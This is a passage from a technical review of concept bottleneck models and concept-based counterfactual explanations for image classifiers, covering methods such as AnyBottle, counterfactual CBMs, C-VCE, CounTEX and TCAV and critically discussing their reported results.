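On Imagenette, an easy set of ten object classes, 34 concepts were enough to match the teacher. An automated agent then names the selected concepts by running small experiments on them, which would be impractical for the whole dictionary.

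The names can still be wrong. The agent named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activate it show what looks more like a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names. They also warn that the program selects concepts to reproduce the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck probably will too.

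### Binary and continuous concepts in AnyBottle

Stammer and colleagues also ran AnyBottle with on/off concepts. The table shows the number of selected concepts and the difference in accuracy from the teacher, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Concepts, binary | Concepts, continuous | Difference, binary | Difference, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
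| Dogs-10 | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

The binary version needed more concepts on every dataset, sometimes more than twice as many, and was less accurate on all but the dogs. The accuracy differences are mostly small, and the largest drop, on skin lesions, also varied a lot between runs. The main drawback of on/off concepts here is therefore the longer list to inspect.

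A continuous value also records how strongly a feature is present, so a binary bottleneck may need extra concepts to make up for losing this information. Some of that information could be leakage. Stammer and colleagues expect discrete values to leak less, but this comparison measures only size, accuracy and how consistent the images for each concept are.

Even the smallest binary set, with 79 concepts, has about 6 × 10²³ possible settings, too many for a program to try them all. But because AnyBottle's final classifier is a weighted sum, the program can search for counterfactuals one class at a time. For each alternative class, it can rank the concepts by how much flipping each one raises that class's score relative to the predicted class's, then flip them in order until the alternative scores higher.

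### Do people make better decisions with a bottleneck model?

Koh and colleagues simulated the person who corrects the model, whereas *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with real people. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people sorted photos of sparrows into Savannah and Le Conte's, using visible features such as "striped chest". The email task was more familiar, but its concepts were more open to interpretation.

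Each model had six concepts. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support, ranging from no help to a predicted label with editable concepts. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of them by design. For the sparrows, the researchers chose photos that clearly showed every feature and checked the concept labels by hand.

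| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw just the label. People working with the model were only slightly more accurate than the model alone, which would have scored 80%.

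The evidence for editing is more mixed. People changed a larger share of the wrongly detected concepts than of the correctly detected ones (33% against 5% for sparrows, and 22% against 9% for emails). They were right on 88% of the sparrow photos where they changed at least one concept, and on 79% of the others. Editing made no significant difference with emails.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow result from 83% to 86%, just significantly better than the label alone (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that this self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because excluding people who never edited did not improve the email result. This only partly addresses the concern, since careful people may have had more to gain in the sparrow task, where they could check the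 concepts against the photo.

In both studies, people who edited concepts also gave the model lower ratings for whether it could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label, though overall trust did not differ significantly. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it. Both tasks had only two classes and six concepts, and Bogani and colleagues caution that a task with more classes would usually need more concepts and demand more of users.

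## Bottleneck models that generate their own counterfactuals

An ordinary concept bottleneck model can compute in one step how its output would change if a concept were different. Finding which concepts would have to change for it to output another class requires a search through the possible concept settings. In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues instead train a bottleneck model to generate the changed concepts.

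### What a search can find

One of their datasets, dSprites, contains simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. Seven on/off concepts record the three shapes, three colours, and whether there are two objects. A picture belongs to class 1 if it contains at least one square or heart, and to class 0 otherwise.

Suppose a picture shows a green heart, and we ask why it is not in class 0. The smallest change is to switch off "heart". But this leaves a colour without a shape, which no picture in the dataset shows. Replacing the heart with an ellipse takes two changes but describes a real picture.

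Researchers judge counterfactuals by their validity (whether the model gives the requested class), proximity (how close they are to the original) and plausibility (whether such a case could occur). Switching off "heart" produces a counterfactual that is valid and as close as possible to the original, but implausible. Plausibility matters even more when a method changes pixels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, since both rely on small changes to the input that alter the prediction.

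A search can guarantee that counterfactuals are valid and minimal. *ASTERYX* (2022) uses a logic solver to list counterfactuals for yes/no features. In its example, a classifier labels a 16-feature record "Democrat", and the solver finds four minimal changes that switch the label to "Republican", one of which alters two features. Dominici and colleagues' model computes each class score as a weighted sum of the concepts, so the quick search described for AnyBottle would work on it too.

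However, a search can combine concepts that don't go together unless someone supplies rules to prevent it. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which searches for concept changes that correct a trained classifier's mistakes, has a rule against adding a concept that is already in the image. Writing a full set of rules for over a hundred bird attributes would be laborious, which is probably the best reason to learn a generator from data.

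### From a green heart to a green ellipse

The counterfactual bottleneck model handles the green heart as follows.

1. A pretrained network encodes the picture, and two small networks turn the result into the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The program draws a continuous code z from this distribution.
2. The concept predictor turns z into concept values c, with "heart" and "green" on and the other five off.
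3. The class predictor turns c into class 1.
4. The user asks for class 0. Another pair of networks takes z, c, the predicted class and the requested class, and outputs the mean and variance for a second code, z′.
5. The same concept predictor turns z′ into c′, with "ellipse" and "green" on.
6. The same class predictor turns c′ into class 0.

The explanation is the difference between c and c′, for example that the picture shows a heart and not an ellipse. This was one of the model's three most common counterfactuals on dSprites. Drawing z′ several times can give different counterfactuals for the same picture.

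The continuous codes represent dependence between concepts. A table giving the probability of every combination of 118 binary bird attributes would need about 3 × 10³⁵ entries, while treating the attributes as independent would produce many impossible birds. Given a code z, the model can draw each attribute independently, because the same code can make both grey wings and a white belly likely.

### The training objective

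During training, the program picks the requested class y′ at random for each picture. It maximises the average of

λ₁ log p(c | z) + log p(y | c) + λ₃ log p(y′ | c′)
− λ₂ KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))
− λ₄ KL(q(z′ | z, c, y, y′) ‖ p(z′ | z, c, y))
− λ₅ KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z′ | z, c, y, y′))
− λ₆ KL(p(z) ‖ p(z′ | z, c, y)).

The three logarithms train the model to predict the labelled concepts and the true class, and to predict the requested class from the changed concepts. The λ₂ term keeps z close to a standard normal distribution, as in an ordinary VAE. The λ₄ term keeps z′ close to a learned distribution that does not depend on the requested class, and the λ₆ term keeps that learned distribution close to the standard normal.

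The λ₅ term penalises the difference between the distributions of z and z′. In one dimension, if both distributions have variance 1 and their means differ by d, the penalty is λ₅d²/2, so doubling d quadruples the penalty.

No term counts the changed concepts, so the model makes few changes only if nearby codes produce similar concepts. No term compares c′ with real examples of the requested class either, so plausibility depends indirectly on the concept predictor, which has learned to output the concept combinations of real pictures.

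### Accuracy, validity and speed

For comparison, Dominici and colleagues attached four existing counterfactual generators to standard bottleneck models. BayCon and C-CHVAE run a new search for every query, while VAE-CF and VCNet learn to generate counterfactuals. The table gives the AUC for predicting the class as a percentage, and its last column gives the range for these four methods.

| Data | Concepts | Classes | AUC, ordinary | AUC, counterfactual | Validity, counterfactual | Validity, others |
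|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 7 | 2 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.4–100.0% |
| Sums of two digits | 20 | 19 | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 82.0–94.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 118 | 200 | 93.0% | 91.4% | 99.0% | 66.2–95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 143 | 10 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 91.0–100.0% |
| Chest x-rays | 19 | 2 | 89.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 93.0–100.0% |

Learning to generate counterfactuals lowers accuracy only slightly by this measure, and the AUC rises on the x-rays. The new model's validity is clearly the best on the digits and birds, which have the most classes. It ties for first on dSprites and CIFAR-10 and is marginally behind on the x-rays, although the paper claims the best validity on every dataset.

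The new model is also much faster than the two searches. It took less than a second on dSprites and a few seconds on the birds, while the searches took over a minute on dSprites and up to a few hours on the birds. But both searches are general-purpose and do not use the weighted sum, so the comparison does not show that every search is slow.

The comparison omits a much simpler method. To find the fewest changes needed, Dominici and colleagues looked up the nearest recorded concept vector belonging to the requested class. That lookup could itself generate counterfactuals. Each would consist of a real bird's attributes and would be valid whenever the model classified that bird correctly. Searching the few thousand recorded vectors would take well under a second.

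Users can also correct a wrong class and ask the model for better concept values. Dominici and colleagues report a lead of up to 78 percentage points in the accuracy of these suggestions. They define this accuracy as the share of correct concepts, which cannot be negative, but their plots extend down to −100%, so the lead is hard to interpret.

### Proximity and plausibility

The paper uses "proximity" for the distance to the training examples and measures closeness to the original by counting changed concepts. On the digit sums, Dominici and colleagues varied the weights of the loss terms to show how validity, closeness to the original and distance from the training examples trade off.

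| Priority in training | Validity | Concepts changed | Distance from training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 99.1% | 19.0% | 4.3% |
| Closeness to training examples | 93.6% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Few changes | 74.4% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

The paper labels the "concepts changed" column only as "sparsity", but its values fit the percentage of the 20 concepts that change. Replacing one digit takes two changes (10%), and replacing both takes four (20%). If this reading is right, the model replaces both digits nearly every time when it prioritizes validity, although replacing one is often enough. When it prioritizes few changes, it makes 1.2 on average, too few to replace even one digit, which would explain why a quarter of the answers fail.

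The counterfactuals can also be long. In the paper's bird example, the model predicts Harris Sparrow and the requested class is Western Gull. The two attribute lists share only underparts colour, eye colour and belly pattern, so moving from one to the other takes 45 changes, such as brown wings to grey and a cone-shaped bill to a dagger-shaped one. This may be close to the minimum for two such different birds, but it amounts to a description of a gull. Asking about a similar sparrow would probably give a more useful answer.

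Dominici and colleagues measure plausibility as the overlap between the generated concept vectors and the recorded ones. On dSprites, their model scores 25 percentage points higher than BayCon and VCNet. However, the plot's axis ends at about 10% for the birds and about 1% for CIFAR-10, so even the best methods rarely reproduce a recorded combination when there are many concepts.

A counterfactual can match the data and still not make sense to an expert. One common x-ray counterfactual changes "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) partly by removing the concept "absent lung markings". Radiologists treat absent markings as a sign of pneumothorax, so removing this concept should make the diagnosis less likely. The cause may be poor concept labels, which came from a pretrained x-ray model.

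Implausible counterfactuals can still be informative. BayCon's most common counterfactual for a green heart adds an ellipse and keeps the heart. The ordinary bottleneck model then outputs class 0, although any picture with a heart belongs to class 1. The counterfactual therefore exposes an error in the class predictor, at least for this setting of the concepts. A generator that always replaced the heart with an ellipse would not reveal this error.

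### Joint training changes the model

The counterfactual bottleneck model learns to classify and to generate counterfactuals at the same time, so the generator influences the classifier it explains. To study this, Dominici and colleagues made colour a misleading clue in dSprites, with 85% of class 1 pictures green and 85% of class 0 pictures red or blue. They then measured each concept's average effect on the predicted class.

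| Concept | Ordinary model, generator added later | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Shape 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Shape 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Two objects | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Colour | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With joint training, the model almost ignores colour and responds more to shape. Dominici and colleagues explain that the generator has to change the class by changing few concepts, which pushes the class predictor to rely on the decisive ones.

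A simplified example shows how this could happen. Let "shape" be on for a square or heart, and suppose that

score = 1.5 × shape + 1.5 × green − 2,

with class 1 above zero. Moving a red ellipse into class 1 requires a change of both shape and colour. If the formula were score = 3 × shape − 1.5, a change of shape would be enough. Since smaller changes usually mean closer codes, the λ₅ penalty favours the simpler formula.

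But score = 3 × green − 1.5 would also need only one change. It does worse because colour matches the class in only 85% of the pictures, while shape always does. If colour had matched perfectly in training, nothing in the objective would clearly favour shape. A model can therefore rely on fewer concepts and still rely on the wrong ones. The effect of "two objects" quadruples in the table, which hints at this problem, since the number of objects is irrelevant once the shapes are known.

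The pattern is similar but less striking on the other datasets. For the most influential tenth of the concepts, the average effect rose from 0.159 to 0.183 on the digits and from 0.0093 to 0.0131 on the birds. For the less influential half, the average effect fell on both datasets, though not significantly on the digits.

There are good reasons to welcome this influence. A developer who has not yet chosen a model can choose one that gives short explanations and responds when a person corrects a concept. The explanations also describe the model in use, because the same class predictor evaluates both the original and the changed concepts.

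Caution is most warranted when a model already exists. If a hospital has tested one x-ray classifier and then trains another jointly with a generator, the new model's explanations do not apply to the tested one. Dominici and colleagues note that one can also train the generator after the classifier, which avoids this problem but gives up the benefits of joint training. A more responsive model is also more sensitive to mistakes, since a wrongly detected concept can change the class as easily as a corrected one.

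Joint training could also let the generator encode the requested class in small differences in the concept values, a form of leakage. Dominici and colleagues criticise VCNet and VAE-CF for relying on such differences, which can change the class even when no concept is on. Yet their implementation also uses continuous concept values during training. They do not report validity after rounding every value in c′ to 0 or 1, which would show whether this matters.

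### From changed concepts to an edited face

The combined effect of 45 changed attributes is hard to picture. C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues presented in July 2026, produces an edited image instead. Two people worked on both C-VCE and the counterfactual bottleneck model.

C-VCE uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. If x₀ is an image and ε is random noise, the noisy version at step t is

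xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε,

where ᾱₜ falls towards zero as the noise increases. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To edit a photo, the program adds enough noise to remove some detail, then takes the noise away in small steps while steering the result towards the requested change.

An ordinary classifier guides this steering poorly because it has learned from clean photos and may fail on noisy ones. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways around the problem. DiME is slow because it reconstructs a clean image for the classifier at every step. MaskDiME makes a one-step estimate of the clean image and edits only the regions that most affect the classifier. It is over 30 times faster than DiME and needs no extra training.

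C-VCE guides image generation with a concept layer inside the denoising network. The first half of the network extracts features from the noisy image, and the concept layer predicts attributes such as "smiling" from them. The second half predicts the noise from these features and the concept values. Because the concept layer learns from noisy images, C-VCE needs no separate noise-resistant classifier for guidance.

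When a user switches a concept, the program makes one noise prediction with the requested concepts c′ and another with the concepts that the network infers from the image. It combines them as

(1 + w) × ε(xₜ, c′) − w × ε(xₜ).

The main experiments use w = 3. If the two predictions for one entry are 0.5 and 0.4, the formula combines them into 0.8, which exaggerates the effect of the switch.

This applies only in the regions that matter most to the concept. Elsewhere, the program replaces the noise prediction with

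(xₜ − √ᾱₜ x̂) / √(1 − ᾱₜ),

where x̂ is the original. Rearranging the earlier formula shows that this is the noise separating xₜ from the original, so removing it brings the original back. (C-VCE does all this on a compressed version of the photo and decodes the result at the end.)

C-VCE still depends on an external classifier in two places. According to the paper's overview diagram, one uses an estimate of the clean image to supply the gradients that select the regions to edit. An external classifier also determines whether the finished edit counts as a flip.

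### Results on CelebA

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with one other method, L-DVCE, which steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients and penalises distance from the original image.

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 97.88% | 99.84% |
| Pixel distance, l₁ | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Pixel distance, l₂ | 0.0389 | 0.0428 |
| Identity preserved | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Face detector fails | 2.44% | 3.84% |
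| sFID (lower is more realistic) | 11.42 | 11.65 |

C-VCE stays closer to the original image but flips slightly fewer labels, despite the paper abstract's claim that it "matches or improves flip rates". Its advantage in distance is 31% in l₁ but only 9% in l₂, which gives large differences more weight. This suggests that it changes less of the image but makes fairly strong changes where it does edit, as expected from a method that protects most regions.

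The realism scores are close, but L-DVCE's sFID worsens to above 24 when the method is pushed towards a 100% flip rate. It also tends to produce glowing teeth. The experiments cover only faces and do not include DiME, MaskDiME or the other methods that Guo and colleagues review.

The main test also reveals little about why a classifier gives a label, because the concept and the class are the same. It switches "smiling" on and checks whether the external classifier now detects a smile. A more informative test would switch "smiling" and check whether a classifier's output for "attractive" changed.

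### What the picture adds and what it can get wrong

A picture shows details that a concept value leaves out, such as how wide the smile is and whether the teeth show. One can also run the complete classifier on the picture, as Tran and colleagues do with their generated pictures.

But unrequested details can come from the training data, as with the faces that Gat and colleagues generated. When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to switch faces to male, it kept long hair but removed make-up. If a classifier then changed its label, removing the make-up might be responsible. Guo and colleagues describe a measure that could help, counting the attributes that change between the original and the edited image, but Oueslati and colleagues do not report it.

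The generator can also fail to make an unusual change. CelebA contains very few women with beards. When the task was to add a beard to a woman, L-DVCE succeeded in 74.83% of cases, often with unconvincing facial hair, and C-VCE succeeded in only 1.27%. Oueslati and colleagues present C-VCE's low rate as an advantage, saying that the method suppresses edits that contradict the data and preserves the original features.

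C-VCE may have changed these faces. The l₁ distance was 0.0182, larger than in the main comparison, where nearly all the edits succeeded. The C-VCE image in the example is also labeled "Female = 0" and "Beard = 1", which would mean a bearded man, but according to the caption, the woman's gender was preserved.

Either outcome leaves the user's question unanswered. Women with beards are rare, but someone checking whether a classifier uses beards to recognise men needs a convincing picture of one. A generator that closely follows the correlations in its training data may be unable to produce one.

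## Putting named concepts to an already trained classifier

An ordinary x-ray classifier that a hospital already uses has no unit for "pneumothorax" or any other named concept, unlike a bottleneck model. One can still look for a concept in the activations of a hidden layer, change those activations, and run the remaining layers. But it is hard to tell whether the classifier uses the concept one has found.

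### Fitting a direction to example photos

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", they run photos of striped things and photos of other things through the image classifier up to a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations at that layer. The concept's direction, v, is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the groups.

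Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors, 2018), measures how the score for a class changes with a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v,

where z is the list of activations for photo x, and h is the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

This measure does not yet answer a counterfactual query, because a tiny step need not change the label. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that such a measure cannot show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for the output.

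The direction may also make a concept seem to matter when the classifier does not use it. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first high for dry grass and the second high for stripes, and the zebra score is twice the first. If most of the striped examples are zebras on grass, both activations separate them from the other photos, and the fitted direction is about (0.71, 0.71). The slope of the zebra score along this direction is then 2 × 0.71 = 1.42, even though the score does not depend on the stripe activation.

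Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues fit each direction many times against different random photos and keep a concept only if its score consistently differs from one half. This rules out directions that matter only by chance, but the grass would still pass this test.

### CounTEX: concepts written as text

CCE, the method in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, uses these directions to build counterfactuals. It adds a weighted mix of the directions to a photo's activations and adjusts the weights until the label changes. Kim, Oh and colleagues, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023), keep this search but replace the example photos with words. They object that collecting photos takes a lot of work and that the direction depends on which photos one picks.

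Their method, CounTEX, relies on CLIP, which places texts and images in the same space. If E is CLIP's text encoder, the direction for "striped" is

v = E("A photo of striped object") − E("A photo of object"),

scaled to length 1. The classifier has its own space, so CounTEX trains two small networks to translate. P turns the classifier's activations for a photo into CLIP's embedding of the same photo, and Q translates back. The training photos need no labels.

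To answer a query, the program looks for weights w that minimise

CE(h(Q(P(z) + Σ wᵢvᵢ)), y′) + α(‖w‖₁ + ‖w‖₂) + β × MSE(P(z), P(z) + Σ wᵢvᵢ).

The first term is small when the classifier's remaining layers, h, output the requested class y′. The second favours few and small weights, and the third, a mean squared error, keeps the new embedding close to the old one. Both α and β are 0.1. A positive weight means the photo needs more of the concept, and a negative weight means less. The search stops as soon as the class changes, so the mix it returns is usually small but not provably the smallest.

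In one example, a classifier labeled an image of a hippopotamus "rhinoceros". For the requested class "hippopotamus", CounTEX gave "water" the highest weight and "field" the lowest. Kim, Oh and colleagues used an image editor to replace the background with water, and the classifier then output "hippopotamus". Most of the rhinoceroses in the training photos stood in fields, and many of the hippopotamuses were in water.

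This is good evidence that the background mattered, but the edit added water and removed the field at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. It is also an easy case for CounTEX because the classifier is a single linear layer on top of CLIP, so there is no need to translate between the classifier's features and CLIP's. The image editor also works from CLIP embeddings.

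In a larger test, Kim, Oh and colleagues used photos of animals and birds with a list of attributes for each class. For example, a good explanation of why a zebra is not a polar bear should rank the attributes that only polar bears have above those that only zebras have. The table gives the AUC for this ranking, where 0.5 is chance.

| Classifier | Animals, CCE | Animals, CounTEX | Birds, CCE | Birds, CounTEX |
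|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP | 0.644 | 0.813 | 0.707 | 0.789 |
| ResNet18 | 0.611 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.775 |
| ResNet50 | 0.581 | 0.732 | 0.681 | 0.734 |

CounTEX scores higher throughout, but the test compares explanations with facts about animals rather than with what the classifier computes. If a classifier recognised zebras only by dry grass, an explanation that named stripes would still score well.

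### Does the classifier use CLIP's directions?

The remaining layers belong to the classifier, so the change of class is its real response to the altered activations. The concept names are less certain. One of the concept lists has 1,197 entries, while a CLIP embedding has 512 numbers, so different mixes of concepts can produce the same change. To turn a polar bear into a grizzly bear, CounTEX gives the highest weights to "brown", "campsite" and "monastery". "Brown" is convincing, and Kim, Oh and colleagues take "campsite" as a sign that the classifier uses backgrounds. But "monastery" probably ranks high only because its direction happens to point partly toward the needed change.

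They defend the translation by measuring its error. For ResNet18, the activations that Q produces differ from the true ones by 0.33 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.71 for two photos of the same class. They also reworded the prompts and got nearly the same ranking of concepts. The similar rankings show that CLIP supplies a stable direction, but not that the classifier uses it. An error of 0.33 is large enough that translating an image's activations and then translating them back might change some labels before any concept is added. Counting those changes would be more informative than measuring distances.

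### Making a network "perceive" a passenger car

Suppose a network labels a picture "freight train". Would it still do so if it perceived a passenger car instead of a freight wagon? Drawing a passenger car into the picture may not answer this, because the network could fail to recognise the drawing. In *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore overwrite the neurons that respond to the concept. They extended the experiments in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025). The method has four steps:

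1. Collect pictures with the concept and pictures without it, typically 200 of each.
2. For every neuron, measure how well its activations separate the two groups.
3. Select the neurons that score above a threshold.
4. For a new picture, replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the pictures with the concept, or over those without it.

The measure that worked best in step 2 is

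1 − ∫ min(f₊(a), f₋(a)) da,

where f₊ and f₋ describe how often the neuron takes each value a with and without the concept. It is 0 if the two curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap.

The main experiments use drawings of trains and a network that identifies an invented category, "type A". A train is type A if it is empty or if it is a war train, and any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. Some trains have a passenger car but no reinforced car and are not type A. If the network were to detect a reinforced car in one of these trains, it should change its output to type A.

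| Concept | Neurons overwritten | Output changes as expected, concept added | Output changes as expected, concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Passenger car | 21 | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The network has about two million neurons, and its output stayed the same at least 98.4% of the time when it should have.

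However, the way the threshold in step 3 is chosen can bias the result. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite lower it until the network's outputs on some validation pictures stop getting closer to what the rules for trains predict. They measure success rates on separate test pictures, so the rates do not simply reflect memorisation. But if the network used passenger cars in a way that broke the rules, this tuning would favour whichever neurons made it appear to follow them.

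De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained small probe networks to detect from the classifier's activations whether a concept was present. When they injected "empty train" into pictures of trains with passenger cars, the probe's output for "passenger car" changed to absent in 95.6% of cases. When they injected "passenger car" into pictures of empty trains, the output for "empty train" changed to absent in only 2%. They conclude that the network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that trains with passenger cars aren't empty. The first result could have a simpler cause. Some neurons may respond to both concepts, so the probe may just be reading the overwritten values.

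De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite claim only that a network's activations differ regularly between pictures with and without a concept, not that the network contains the abstract concept itself. They argue that when a concept is injected, the outputs and related concepts change as if the network had perceived it. This reply is reasonable for the train network, because the edits change the output when they should and not otherwise.

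The method also worked on real traffic signs, where the output was as expected in 91.4% to 100% of cases when the edit added or removed a black symbol or a black band. The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, in the validation photos of ImageNet, a large photo collection. This cut a classifier's accuracy on the breed from 70% to 36%. Injecting the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 neurons raised it to 64%. But all 98 example photos of the concept showed Rhodesian ridgebacks, so the neurons may represent the whole breed rather than just its face. A useful control would be to inject the concept while the classifier processes photos of other dogs and count how many it labels as ridgebacks.

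### Concepts that suffice and concepts whose loss changes the class

A single concept often doesn't fully explain a prediction, so Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the predicted class the same when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the class when all other concepts are kept. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect.

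Suppose a classifier has the invented formula

score = 2 × harbour + 1 × sea + 1 × freight − 1.5

and outputs "ship" when the score is above zero. In one photo, all three concepts are present.

| Concepts kept | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.5 | Ship |
| Harbour and sea | 1.5 | Ship |
| Harbour and freight | 1.5 | Ship |
| Sea and freight | 0.5 | Ship |
| Harbour | 0.5 | Ship |
| Sea | −0.5 | Other |
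| Freight | −0.5 | Other |
| None | −1.5 | Other |

The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {sea, freight}. The contrastive explanations are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, freight}, because erasing either pair leaves only one concept, which is not sufficient alone. Every contrastive set must share a concept with every abductive set, since otherwise erasing it would leave a sufficient set intact. One of the paper's search programs uses this relation to find both kinds of explanation together.

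With 300 concepts, no program can try every combination. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They can then check that a set of concepts is sufficient by erasing all the others and running the classifier once.

The assumption can fail. Suppose the photo also shows wheels, which have a weight of −1. With only the harbour left in the photo, the score is 0.5 and the class is ship. Restoring the wheels lowers the score to −0.5, so the harbour alone does not guarantee the class. When Canizales and colleagues restored up to ten random concepts to their most widely applicable abductive sets, the prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the classifier and the images. For some classifiers, then, a "sufficient" set is sufficient only when nearly everything else is absent.

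They prove that minimal contrastive sets do not depend on this assumption. But the proof compares each set with all its smaller subsets, whereas two of their three search programs shrink a set by trying to drop one concept at a time. If the assumption fails, those two programs can miss a smaller set.

### Erasing a concept from an embedding

The concepts again come from CLIP. Canizales and colleagues average the embeddings of many captions for each word and use linear maps to translate between CLIP and the classifier. They compare three ways of erasing a concept. Their own method makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the concept's strength to zero without changing those of the other concepts.

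For example, let the direction for harbour be (1, 0), the direction for sea (0.6, 0.8), and the photo's embedding (1, 1). Multiplying the embedding by each direction entry by entry and adding the results gives a strength of 1 for harbour and 1.4 for sea. Removing the harbour part leaves (0, 1), which also lowers sea to 0.8. The new method gives (0, 1.75), which keeps sea at 1.4. This isolates the change to harbour, but it may produce an embedding that no photo would have.

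A concept's strength can also be negative, and erasing the concept then raises its strength to zero. In one explanation for deer, the predicted class changes when "rack" goes from positive to zero and "industrial" goes from negative to zero. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the negative concept distinguishes antlers from storage racks, and that the classifier may separate these meanings internally. But for a classifier trained only on photos, the ambiguity of the word "rack" must come from CLIP's text encoder.

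### From taxis to jackets in satellite images

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers on photos of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. They grouped the images by how the classifier labelled them, for example cars it labelled correctly. An image often had hundreds of explanations, but a few explanations applied to many images. In each of the four groups they examined most closely, at least one method of erasing concepts produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. The table lists some concepts that were enough on their own under the paper's new erasure method.

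| Classifier | Correctly labelled images | Sufficient concept | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Frogs | Reptile | 94% |
| ResNet18 | Cars | Taxi | 86% |
| CLIP | Deer | Hunting | 74% |
| VGG19 | Cats | Milk | 57% |
| VGG19 | Annual crops, from satellite | Jacket | 88% |

Some concepts make sense, such as "taxi" for cars, but others do not, such as "jacket" for a satellite image of a field. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that VGG19's odd concepts may come from the linear maps rather than from the classifier. They checked the maps with concept activation vectors fitted in the classifier's own space. After translation to CLIP and back, with nothing erased, the strength of "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19. Poor translation is unlikely to be the only cause, though, because "fairy" and "coal" were among the leading explanations when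 CLIP itself classified crops.

The answers also depend on the method used to erase a concept. Erasing "civic" alone changed the class of 88% of the cars with LEACE and 47% with SPLiCE, both existing methods. With the new method, the most common contrastive set for cars contained six concepts and applied to only 19% of the cars.

Canizales and colleagues test their explanations in two ways. When they split a group of images in two, the most frequent explanations mostly recur, and when they mix several groups, each of these explanations covers a smaller share of the images. The explanations therefore reflect how the classifier treats a particular group. But any direction that rises and falls with the class score would pass both tests, whatever its name. Repeating the search with random directions in place of the named concepts would show how much the names contribute.

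They also tried removing the concepts from the images themselves. For example, they used an image editor to take the sea and the freight out of ship images, sometimes putting dirt or grass under the ship. Across all the classes they tried, 96% of the edited images kept their original label, although erasing the same concepts from the embeddings had changed it. The embeddings of the edited images still had positive strengths for the removed concepts.

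Canizales and colleagues infer that the network fills in the sea from context, such as the presence of a ship. Alternatively, the direction named "sea" may partly represent ships, in which case the explanation shows little more than that the network needs ship-like features to classify an image as a ship. Comparing the strength of "sea" in photos of empty water and of ships in dry dock would help distinguish these possibilities.

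## Counterfactuals when concepts depend on one another

When Canizales and colleagues erase "harbour" from an embedding, they leave the strengths of all other concepts unchanged. For some concepts, it is less obvious that the rest should stay the same. If a classifier labels a photo of a woman "young" and we ask whether it would still do so if she were not young, we have to decide whether her hair should also turn grey.

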